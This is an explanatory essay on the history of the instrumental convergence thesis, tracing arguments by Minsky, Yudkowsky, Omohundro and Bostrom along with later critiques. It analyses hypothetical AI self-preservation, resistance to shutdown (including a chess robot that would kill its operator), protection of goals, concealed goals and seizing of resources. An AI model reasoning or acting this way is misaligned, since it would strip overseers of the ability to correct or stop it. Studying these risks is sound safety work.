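# Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" and Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will": the first arguments for instrumental convergence

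## Means, ends and the paperclip example, up to 2003

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different aims have reason to pursue the same few means, such as staying in operation, keeping their aims unchanged and gaining resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2007 and 2008, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom restated it as a named thesis in 2012 and again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

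The claim comes up mainly in debates about artificial intelligence, because it implies that a machine could come into conflict with people even if no one built it to be hostile. If nearly any aim gives a capable machine a reason to stop its operators from switching it off, then giving it a harmless-looking aim does not make it safe. Omohundro and Bostrom both used terms from decision theory. Two imaginary machines, one meant to prove a theorem and the other to make paperclips, were already being discussed before either of them wrote out the argument.

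### Goals and utility

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. Suppose a woman's final goal, at least for the day, is to be at her sister's wedding. Catching the 9.40 train is an instrumental goal, and she will drop it if she learns that the line is closed. Writers around 2000 often used "supergoal" or "top goal" for a final goal and "subgoal" for an instrumental one.

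A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. Suppose the woman assigns 100 to arriving on time, 40 to arriving late and 0 to missing the wedding. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the train gets her there on time nine times in ten and late otherwise, its expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. If driving gets her there on time seven times in ten and late otherwise, its expected utility is 82, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the train.

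If she also carries the fare for a taxi, and a taxi would get her there on time in half the cases where she would otherwise be late, the value of the train journey rises three points to 97. The money helps her even though it appears nowhere in her utility function. It would similarly help a man going to a job interview, or one going to burgle the house next to the church. This is a simple case of instrumental convergence, though the taxi fare would be of no use to her if she lived across the road from the church.

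### The machine that wanted a proof

Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, imagined an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The AI's computers are too weak for the job, so it takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones.

The example seems to have travelled partly by word of mouth. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design study for the Singularity Institute, wrote down a version in which the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", meaning matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity along the way. He recalled first hearing it, in slightly different words, from Minsky. Minsky certainly had the underlying worry. In the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, Minsky (1984) warned that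 the more freedom people give a program to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to accidents. He thought that if programs could make themselves more powerful, slight carelessness in their design could lead them to "place their goals ahead of ours". The worry had appeared earlier in fiction. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* lists Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines ordered to guard people from harm end up interfering in every part of their lives and lobotomising those who resist.

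A theorem-proving machine could have reason to turn a whole planet into computers, because more computing power raises the chance of finding a proof and the machine's goal gives no weight to harm to anything else. The last few million tonnes of rock may add very little to that chance, but as Yudkowsky pointed out, a tiny gain is enough when the goal places no value on leaving things as they are.

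Yudkowsky saw two ways such a catastrophe could happen. A machine with wider goals, including human welfare, might fail to foresee the damage. He thought this became less likely as a machine grew more intelligent, and he expected smaller mistakes of the same kind to appear in the laboratory first. Alternatively, the designers might make the proof the machine's only final goal, which he called "sheer gibbering stupidity". People want a proof for further reasons, and they want somebody to be alive to read it. A designer who turns a human instrumental goal into a machine's final goal leaves those reasons out.

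Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. This result does not test Minsky's example, which assumes a machine with a single goal and no limit on the resources it may use to pursue it.

Yudkowsky also stated the general claim, six years before Omohundro. Under the heading "Convergent Subgoals", he wrote that certain subgoals serve many possible supergoals and "will pop up even if not designed". His main example was becoming more effective. He treated survival as a corollary, with a qualification. A typical set of goals requires that the future contain some effective agent with those same goals. The agent's own survival is the simplest way to arrange that, but an agent with the same goals arriving from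 the star Aldebaran would do just as well.

Yudkowsky immediately noted exceptions. An agent with a one-off goal that no later event can undo has no further reason to exist once it has reached that goal. A mind whose final goal is to end itself will not form the subgoal of survival. Convergence also does not override the goals of any particular system, so an AI that cares about human welfare will not turn human bodies into computers just because most other AIs would. For that reason Yudkowsky did not regard convergent subgoals as "a killer problem". The idea and some of its limits were therefore in print by June 2001. Yudkowsky had explained why a few subgoals recur, but he had not shown from a general account of rational choice that they must.

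### Bostrom's paper of 2003

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) surveyed the moral questions that a superintelligence would raise. He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. The paper takes up six pages of the conference proceedings and mentions paperclips twice.

The paperclips first appear in a list of ways in which superintelligence differs from other technologies. One entry is that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives, and Bostrom gave two contrasting examples. A superintelligence might have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no urge to rebel. Or it might have a completely arbitrary goal, "such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom saw no reason to expect the human motives that people tend to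 imagine in a very intelligent machine, such as resentment of its masters or a mature conscience.

Bostrom returned to the paperclip example near the end of the paper, where he asked whether to speed up or delay the development of superintelligence. One risk is that its makers fail to give it philanthropy as its top goal. They might want it to serve only themselves, or a well-meaning team might make a big mistake in designing the goal system and produce a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom added a less dramatic possibility, a world that looks desirable to us now but has permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. He still did not recommend delay. He expected superintelligence to arrive sooner or later anyway, and to help with other dangers such as nanotechnology in war, so he concluded that building it as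 soon as possible, with great care, would minimise overall risk.

Between the two passages, Bostrom made an argument that he called elementary and that later became one of the main arguments for instrumental convergence. An agent judges its options by their consequences for the goals it holds at the time. Suppose its top goal is X, and it is considering whether to turn itself into an agent that wants Y. If the change would make X less likely, it is a bad option by the agent's current goals, and a rational agent will not choose it. Bostrom illustrated this with friendship, saying that someone who seeks to become a person who wants to hurt you is not your friend now.

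In 2003 Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will stay friendly, or at least will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness, and he presented this as good news. He limited the reasoning to systems with a definite goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. It need not apply to human beings, who have competing drives and may have no top goal at all. Bostrom took this limit as a reason to build superintelligence with a definite goal structure and a clear top goal.

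But the argument works whatever X is. It applies to paperclips as well as friendliness, which is why the machine in Bostrom's earlier passage resists attempts to alter its goal. Because a mistaken goal would be protected as well as a good one, designers who follow his advice about architecture must get the goal right the first time. Yudkowsky had noticed this problem two years before. He agreed that a friendly AI would reject unfriendly changes to itself, but he put "preserving the current supergoal content" on his list of convergent subgoals to avoid, since an AI that guards its present goals at all costs cannot outgrow its programmers' errors. His remedy was to have the AI treat its own statement of its goals as possibly wrong or incomplete.

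### Whose paperclips, and what went wrong

It is uncertain who first thought of the paperclip example. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips on 11 March 2003 on the Extropians mailing list, a discussion list for futurists. He mentioned them in passing, as something a hostile AI might devote itself to, and did not explain how it would acquire that goal. Bostrom presented his paper that summer. According to a web forum comment researched with the AI model Claude, the conference took place in Baden-Baden between 28 July and 2 August, and the paper was on Bostrom's website by 5 August. Bostrom's note on the paper confirms the year and the volume of proceedings, but not the exact dates. Since conferences ask for papers in advance, Bostrom may well have been writing his before Yudkowsky posted the message.

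According to the forum comment, discussion of paperclips on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky founded, began in June 2004. But Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was already debating the subject there on 15 February of that year. A search that missed this message could have missed others, so finding nothing older than March 2003 is only weak evidence that nothing older exists. Yudkowsky believes that he wrote an earlier and fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. The comment's poster found no sign that anybody had.

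Reference pages have also changed whom they credit with the paperclip example. The older LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* credits Bostrom with the first description. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *paperclip maximizer* shows an editor changing the origin to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003. The later entry, the Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, points to Yudkowsky's post on the Extropians list. Bostrom's paper cites *Creating Friendly AI*, so he knew Yudkowsky's work, but he named no source for the paperclips. Going by the dated documents, Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention, and Bostrom wrote the earliest known description of what such a machine would do.

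Bostrom and Yudkowsky also came to draw different lessons from the paperclip example. In Bostrom's version, the programmers specify the wrong goal. In Yudkowsky's later account, according to the Alignment Forum entry, the humans gave the AI some other goal, but its internal processes converged on one that nobody chose. That goal happens to be making tiny molecular shapes something like paperclips, hence the new name "squiggle maximizer". AI safety researchers call the designers' mistake a failure of outer alignment and the unchosen goal a failure of inner alignment.

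Yudkowsky's early writings offer little support for his later account. In the message of February 2004, he told a correspondent that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which treats the goal as something the builder puts in. But that is one remark in a long thread, and the post of March 2003 leaves the question open, so he may have had the lesson he later described in mind all along. The difference matters a good deal for remedies, because more careful specification would fix the mistake Bostrom described but would do nothing about a goal that emerges in training. It matters much less for instrumental convergence, which concerns what a capable agent has reason to do once it has a goal, wherever the goal came from.

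### An illustration and an argument

According to the Alignment Forum entry, the example is meant to convey two ideas. The first is that a highly intelligent machine can have an aim that people find worthless, which Bostrom later called the orthogonality thesis. The second is instrumental convergence, meaning that a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips still has reason to take control of matter and energy, prevent anyone from shutting it off and keep its goal unchanged. It would also improve its own intelligence, because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. In a reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) reproduces Yudkowsky's short version of the argument, in which the machine does not hate you, but you are made of atoms that it could use, and leaving you alive means giving them up.

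Paperclips suit this purpose because nobody has strong feelings about them and nobody is likely to build the machine. The same entry also gives an example with a nobler aim, in which a machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could achieve it by vaporising everyone.

Still, the argument that the machine would seize everything it can depends largely on particular features of the example. The goal has no upper limit, since one more paperclip is always better, and the machine values nothing else. Paperclips are made of matter, so seizing matter directly supplies the raw material. The machine is also so powerful that it can seize things with almost no effort. Without these features, the conclusion is less obvious. A machine that has to make a small, fixed number of paperclips and already has enough wire has no evident reason to acquire more matter, although Bostrom later argued that even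 a limited goal of this kind could give a machine reason to go on acquiring resources.

Minsky's machine lacks some of these features, since a proof is not made of matter and the machine needs only one. It still tries to take over the planet's resources until it has the proof, and when two such different goals lead to the same means, it is reasonable to suspect a common cause. But Minsky and Bostrom picked their examples to be striking, which makes them a poor sample of possible goals, and the mind that aims to end itself already rules out a claim about every goal. A claim about most goals needs either a way of counting goals and situations or a premise about how agents choose that holds for any goal, and no single story can supply either. Omohundro looked for that premise in the theory of rational choice.

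## Omohundro's argument from rational self-improvement, 2007–2008

Omohundro ran a company called Self-Aware Systems, which was working on AI that could understand its own behaviour and rewrite its own code. In September 2007, at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, he argued that such a system would become more predictable as it rewrote itself. According to his *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, self-improvement pushes systems of every design towards the same kind of agent, the rational agent of economics textbooks. An outsider could then predict a good deal about such a system without knowing its code.

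Any computation or physical task uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work). Having more of these resources helps with almost any goal. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) derived four drives from this: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity.

Efficiency means getting more out of the resources a system already has. Omohundro's "resource balance principle" says to move resources between parts until a small addition to any part would raise expected utility by the same amount. If a body would benefit more from a slightly larger heart than from using the same space for its lungs, the heart should grow and the lungs should shrink. He worried most about acquisition, the drive to gain more resources. Even a chess machine has a reason to build a spaceship, because most of the universe's resources are in space.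 Creativity, the search for new ways to raise utility, seemed to him the most human of the four drives, and he thought it might lead to music, love and poetry.

Omohundro chose the word "drive" by analogy with human drives, though Bostrom later objected to the term. A system does not have to follow a drive that contradicts its top-level goals, but resisting the drive has an economic cost.

### The argument in order

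Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, held in Memphis in March 2008. Its abstract defines drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Creativity is no longer among the drives. Omohundro had ten minutes to present the argument in Memphis, and his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript he revised and approved, states it compactly.

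Omohundro began by defining an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The definition applies whatever the goal is and however the system was built.

A powerful enough system can modify its own software and hardware. Finding a faster algorithm takes effort once and then helps with every later task, so the system has a strong reason to look for one. But a rewrite that subtly changes its goals would also affect everything it does afterwards. The system therefore has reason to study itself before changing anything, and to state its goals clearly enough for later versions to pursue them.

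Omohundro thought it hopeless to forbid self-improvement. A system with a good reason to modify itself would look for a way around any lock on its code, and a system built to feel revulsion at modifying itself could build a proxy to make the changes. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib disputes that AIs will want to improve themselves. Omohundro's own warning about altered goals partly supports Salib's doubt, since a system that cannot check what a rewrite does to its goals has a reason not to modify itself.

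Stating goals clearly leads to a utility function, because a robot meant to play both chess and checkers must sometimes choose between them.

Omohundro then had to explain why a system would go on to maximise expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro saw no reason to assume that an AI with a complicated history would obey these axioms, so he tried to show that disobeying them puts an agent at a disadvantage. He used the word "vulnerability" for a weakness that uses up an agent's resources without any benefit by the agent's own standards.

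His simplest case is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives from Chicago to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago, each time moving to a city it prefers. If each leg costs $100, the agent ends the loop $300 poorer, with the same reason to set off again. Inconsistent attitudes to risk can cause similar losses, because a bookmaker can offer bets that the agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. According to Omohundro, an agent with no such vulnerabilities must act as if it maximised expected utility.

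Evolution removes vulnerabilities too, but only those that do harm. In the San Francisco talk, Omohundro described a bird that mistook its reflection in his family's shiny car bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours every day for a month. Birds had not evolved around shiny bumpers, so evolution had not removed this weakness. A self-improving system could search for weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited and fix those that didn't take too many resources. Perfect rationality is the limit of this process, which Omohundro expected real systems to approach but not reach.

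### Protecting the goal

Omohundro argued, as Bostrom had in 2003, that an agent has reason to protect its present goals. Omohundro's example was a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books.

The system must also protect the way it measures success. For example, a chess robot might count its wins in a memory register. If its utility function depends only on the number in the register, it can raise that number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to "wireheading", in which laboratory rats pressed a lever to stimulate their pleasure centres and refused food. If the utility function instead depends on games actually won, a false count doesn't increase the robot's utility and could mislead it, so it has reason to keep the register accurate. Omohundro did not explain in the talk how to give a machine a goal about the world when it learns about the world only through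 such records.

He allowed three exceptions to goal preservation:

- **A utility function that refers to itself.** If an agent's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, it does best by overwriting that function.
- **Storage costs.** If a utility function takes up a lot of memory, the agent may gain by deleting parts it never expects to use.
- **Commitment.** An agent may add a taste for costly revenge to its utility function and show the change to an opponent, so that its threat to retaliate becomes credible.

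Omohundro considered the first two unlikely in practice. The case of commitment, which he credited to Carl Shulman, may be much less rare. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI could have an instrumental reason to change its utility function in order to bargain, make promises and resist blackmail, if others can at least partly observe the function. They suggest that AIs in very competitive surroundings might even converge on nearly the same utility function. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added some cases of his own. A system that has run out of money might accept payment for adopting the promotion of a marketer's products as one of its goals, and a defeated military system might accept partial changes to its goals to avoid destruction. In all the cases of bargaining and surrender, the change serves the agent's present goals, so goal preservation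 is only a means, and an agent can have reason to give it up.

### The chess robot and its plug

The last steps concern survival and resources. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so by its own standards it has reason to prevent this. In the 2013 version, Omohundro added that if the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. The robot could also use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

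In an invented example, a robot plays ten games a day for 100 days, and its utility is the number of games it plays. There is a 50% chance that its operator will unplug it after day 10. If it does nothing, it will play either 100 or 1,000 games, for an expected total of 550. It could build a safeguard that would remove the risk but take time in which it could have played 50 games. It would then be sure of playing 950, so it builds the safeguard even though no one gave it a goal of survival.

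The same calculation comes out differently if the designer changes the utility function or the circumstances change:

| What counts, and the risk | Expected utility without the safeguard | Expected utility with it | Does the robot build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games; 50% risk | 550 | 950 | Yes |
| Today's games only | 10 | 10 at most | No |
| All games, minus 500 for blocking the operator; 50% risk | 550 | 450 | No |
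| The same penalty; operator certain to unplug it | 100 | 450 | Yes |
| The same penalty; 50% risk; 1,000 days of play | 5,050 | 9,450 | Yes |

If the robot scores points only for today's games, it has nothing to gain from still running on day 11. If it loses 500 points for blocking the operator, it still has a reason to stay plugged in, but a stronger reason to leave the operator alone. This is what Omohundro meant by "unless explicitly counteracted". A drive is one of the considerations that the utility function generates, and a designer can make others outweigh it.

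However, the designer must make the penalty large enough. In the original case any penalty above 400 would do, but a penalty of 500 fails if the robot is sure that the operator will act, or if it has 1,000 days of chess ahead of it. The penalty must also cover every way of blocking the operator, including indirect ones. A robot penalized only for what it does itself could build a second machine to block the operator, like the system that uses a proxy to edit its code.

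### Can a chess program want anything outside chess?

Ten years later, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, rejected the whole chess example. The post starts from how people write chess programs. The programmer defines a search space, here the positions and moves of chess, and the program searches it for good moves. The program's goal has meaning only inside that space. More computing power improves the search, but it cannot lead the program to consider robbing a bank, because robbing a bank is not a move in chess.

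This is correct about ordinary chess programs. But Omohundro had defined an intelligent system as one that acts in the world, and his robot can do more than move pieces. The post already addresses this reply and calls it begging the question. It concedes that a program whose actions go beyond chess could well find the tactics Omohundro described, and that nobody should be surprised if a military drone that has learned chess kills its opponent.

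The two sides largely agree on the conditional claim but disagree about which systems it covers. Omohundro was partly responsible for this disagreement, because he told his audience in Memphis that the argument applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI, including all the systems discussed at the conference. For the argument to apply, a system needs more than greater skill at a task such as chess. It also needs a wide enough range of actions and a model of the world good enough for it to recognize that someone can switch it off.

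### Would a far-sighted machine behave well?

Omohundro had warned that without goals to the contrary, AIs would probably pursue resources as human sociopaths do. The AI researcher Mark Waser replied within the year. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008), he proposed that ethics is an attractor for intelligent behaviour, meaning that intelligent systems tend to move towards it from many different starting points. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2008), he applied the claim to goal-driven systems in general and attributed human wrongdoing to a lack of foresight and intelligence.

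Waser's evidence was human beings, who have goals and could use more resources, yet most of them pursue these within the law most of the time. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser (2014) recalled his original reasoning that an agent with enough foresight will realise that ignoring other people's interests works only until "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". He also reported that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied in 2010 by asking what happens if the AI is so powerful that the villagers cannot threaten it.

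Waser argued that goal-driven agents have a reason to cooperate because cooperation helps them achieve their goals, but this reason weakens as an agent needs others less. Omohundro had considered how a weaker party might preserve a stronger one's reason to cooperate. In San Francisco he described "energy encryption", in which a weak system scrambles its store of free energy so that only it can make the energy usable again. A stronger system would then gain more by trading than by conquest, but this requires the weaker one to have something the stronger one cannot simply take.

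In 2014 Waser still believed that the advantages of many diverse minds over a single huge one would eventually make sociability the stronger drive. But he conceded that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and he recommended building in moral emotions that the machine could not remove. This recommendation is close to Omohundro's advice to counteract the drives explicitly.

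### Does avoiding exploitation require expected utility?

The step from vulnerabilities to expected utility has drawn the most technical criticism. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) traced the claim that agents must maximise expected utility or be open to exploitation, apparently to its origin in Omohundro's first 2007 paper, and argued that no theorem establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but their theorem does not involve exploitation.

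Thornley's main objection concerns the axiom of completeness, which requires that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. When an agent is indifferent, a small improvement to one option is enough to make the agent prefer it. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, for example, will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with such gaps does not maximise expected utility.

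An agent with such a gap can avoid being exploited by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, it could swap the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, because it has no preference in either swap. It would then have lost a dollar. With the policy, it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up. Thornley showed that, if the agent's strict preferences are consistent and it can foresee the offers, the policy protects it from every trap of this kind and never makes it act against its preferences. Omohundro's traveller does lose money through circular preferences, but this does not rule out preferences with gaps. Thornley found that Omohundro had also neglected continuity, an axiom about trading off risks.

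Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) makes a more careful case for the axioms by describing sequences of trades that leave violators worse off, but Thornley points out that its arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. In the comments on Thornley's post, one critic proved a small theorem of the kind Thornley said was missing. It shows that an agent must have consistent preferences if it will always name a price for swapping one world for another and no one can pump it for money. The theorem assumes completeness, because such an agent has a price for every swap. Thornley and the critic eventually agreed on the mathematics, but not on whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake. A later post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, made the general claim more precise and proved it false.

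A machine might also fall short of perfect maximisation for practical reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, noted that people are open to exploitation in theory but rarely lose money to the same trick repeatedly. A machine that loses only small sums has little reason to rebuild itself, and it might even have reason not to. A strict maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out, so a machine with a poor understanding of its own values could permanently lose some of them in the conversion. Calculating the expected utility of every possible action also takes more computation than any real system can perform, as Omohundro acknowledged. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still offers the theorems as one reason to expect utility maximisers, but it calls the assumption of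 unlimited computing power a serious drawback. Another reason it gives, which does not depend on exploitation, is that developers commonly build in an objective directly by training AI agents with a numerical reward.

Much of Omohundro's argument holds without the disputed step. He needs that step to claim that self-improvement turns systems of every design into expected-utility maximisers, and so for any prediction that relies on exact maximisation, such as the resource balance principle. The reasons for self-improvement, self-protection, goal protection and resource acquisition require only that an agent prefer some futures to others and foresee which actions lead to them. A chess robot that ignored probabilities and considered only the worst case would still build the safeguard, because the worst case is 100 games without it and 950 with it. But a robot that considered only the best case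 would not build it, because the best case is 1,000 games without it and 950 with it.

A robot with a preferential gap between a short career and a long one has no reason to give anything up for the longer one, however well it foresees the future. If a capable agent need not have complete preferences, a designer may be able to leave such a gap on purpose.

### From "will" to "could"

In their 2014 study from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong and his co-authors used Omohundro's paper as one of five case studies of famous AI predictions. They divided its thesis in two. They judged the weak version, that an AI of generic design could end up with the drives, "nearly certainly true". The strong version, that such an AI very probably would, needs further assumptions. One is that the benefits of becoming harder to exploit outweigh the drawbacks. Another is that AIs will have fairly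 simple goals. This assumption is needed because any sequence of decisions can be described as maximising some utility function if the function is complicated enough. Many people also show little interest in becoming more rational or more powerful, so a defender of the strong version has to explain why machines would differ.

The assessors thanked Bostrom for advice and the Singularity Institute for support, and Omohundro sat on that institute's advisory board, so they were not complete outsiders. But their case study hardly defended the paper as written, since Omohundro had said that the drives *will* appear. They suggested treating his agent as economists treat supply and demand curves, as a simplified model that remains useful even where it is wrong. A designer who thinks a particular AI is safer than the model can then say exactly where the two differ.

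In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) made his arguments much more briefly, without mentioning exploitation or expected utility. For self-protection, he argued that if your goal is to play good chess, and you will play none once you are turned off, then you should try to avoid being turned off. He gave similar one-sentence arguments for gaining resources, keeping the goal, making copies and improving algorithms.

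He said that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood the logic, but that adults had stood up at his lectures, red in the face, and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. He now applied the drives to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies and bacteria. He called the exceptions "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning yourself off, and thought them irrelevant to most real systems. But his sentence gives only a reason to resist being turned off, and the chess robot with a 500-point penalty has that reason and still leaves the operator alone. How often agents act on that reason depends on what else they value and what they can do. Omohundro called for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems to settle such questions, and welcomed a formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares as a start.

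## Bostrom's two theses, 2012–2014

Omohundro had tried to infer from the way machines improve themselves what they will want. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) asked what anyone could predict about a very intelligent machine without knowing its final goal, and answered with two theses.

The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this definition, a machine could be extremely intelligent and aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom took no position on whether such a goal would be irrational in some richer sense. He borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so prefers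 agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. The man may be irrational, but he can still plan superbly. Bostrom argued similarly that even if there are moral facts that motivate everyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly yet lack the faculty for understanding them.

On its own, this thesis makes a machine's behaviour harder to predict, because knowing how intelligent the machine is doesn't reveal its goals. Bostrom saw three ways to predict its behaviour anyway. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it. If engineers make it by copying a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, though the copying could corrupt them. If nobody knows its goal, one can still ask which means would serve most of the goals it might have, but answering that requires a second thesis.

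### What helps, and what agents will do

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argued that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, compared such goals to eyesight, which has evolved repeatedly because it is useful in nearly all environments.

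An agent will pursue something useful only if it notices that the thing would help and finds it a better use of its time and resources than the alternatives. Speaking Mandarin would help many people with many aims, but most adults who don't speak it never learn, because they have better uses for the time. Bostrom argued that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice what would help. He dealt with the second condition case by case, through exceptions. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* recounts how the philosopher Dmitri Gallow later distinguished the thesis that power is useful for a relevant range of goals from the thesis that superintelligent agents will pursue it.

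Bostrom's formal statement of the instrumental convergence thesis concerns "many intelligent agents", but he introduced it by saying that "almost any intelligent agent" is likely to pursue some of these instrumental goals. The difference matters to anyone hoping to build an agent that does not pursue them, since "many" allows for a large class of such agents.

Bostrom avoided Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge that people need willpower to resist. Most people have good reasons to file a tax return, whatever their other goals, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

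### Survival and fixed goals

The first of Bostrom's five convergent values is self-preservation. Like Omohundro's chess robot, an agent can usually do more for its final goal if it stays in operation, provided the goal extends into the future. Bostrom claimed only that agents would care about survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy. According to Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (3)* (2014), Bostrom considered an AI that encourages its own destruction because it expects a successor to achieve the same goals.

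Bostrom thought that for software, goal-content integrity, or keeping one's present final goals unchanged, was in a sense more fundamental than survival. He argued, much as he had in 2003, that an agent serves its present final goals best by keeping them. The argument does not apply to instrumental goals, which an intelligent agent will revise whenever it learns something relevant.

Bostrom allowed that an agent may sometimes have reason to change its final goals. An agent that nobody trusts may miss out on good deals, so it might make keeping its word a final goal and let others verify the change. Other agents may care what its goals are, which can give it a reason to change them to please or frustrate those agents. It may also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Like Omohundro, Bostrom mentioned that an agent could save storage by dropping a part of its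 utility function that will rarely matter. People change their goals too. For example, someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to value that child for its own sake.

Danaher found it odd that an agent would change its final goals to gain trust. He would expect it to keep its real goals and pretend to have others. He added that if agents change their final goals this easily, Bostrom's later argument about catastrophe loses some support, because it seems to assume stable goals.

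### Intelligence and technology

Better reasoning and more information usually lead to better decisions, so Bostrom expected many agents to seek cognitive enhancement. But he did not expect them to remove every inconsistency in their thinking. Omohundro had relied on the threat of exploitation to explain why machines would become rational. Bostrom replied that an agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or that refuses all bets, has little to lose from incoherent probabilities and saves the effort of correcting them. His case for convergence therefore does not need the claim that Thornley later attacked, that avoiding exploitation leads agents to maximize expected utility.

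An agent with access to reliable expert advice may also have little need for intelligence of its own. Thinking takes time, storage and processing power, and sometimes the benefits don't justify using them. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

In standard models of decision-making, information never has negative value, because an agent can always ignore it. Bostrom noted that these models assume, among other things, that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. Without that assumption, ignorance can be useful. If robbers can tell that a night guard does not know the combination to the safe, they have no reason to threaten him for it.

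Bostrom expected an agent to have a very strong reason to enhance its cognition in one special case, when its goals are fairly unbounded and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence, because it could then shape the future according to its preferences.

His fourth value, technological perfection, means finding more efficient ways to turn what an agent has into what it values. An agent that builds things might look for cheaper materials. The agent must weigh the gain in efficiency against what it takes to develop the technology, learn to use it and fit it in with everything else. Whether a technology counts as an improvement depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers whose skills would become worthless had good instrumental reasons to oppose them.

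Bostrom made a stronger prediction about a superintelligent singleton, an agent with no significant rivals that can decide global policy alone. He expected it to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world, probably including self-replicating spacecraft. But it might not develop a technology if it had no use for it, if its final goal forbade it, or if it had made a binding promise not to. If it feared that it might one day break apart, it might also avoid weapons that would make the collapse worse.

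### Resources and the 32 paperclips

Bostrom argued that a machine could have reason to keep gathering resources even without the desire for status that often leads people to gather far more than they need. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any goal, and it could always build more computers, backups or defences. He therefore called it "entirely unwarranted" to suppose that a machine with no rivals would stop at enough computers to run its own mind.

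Those resources would also become easy to get. Once a singleton had launched one successful self-copying probe, the probe's descendants could colonise much of the observable universe without further effort from the singleton, assuming that nobody lives there. Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence whose goals concerned only its home planet would have reason to collect resources elsewhere, because it could use them to calculate better plans for the planet and to defend it.

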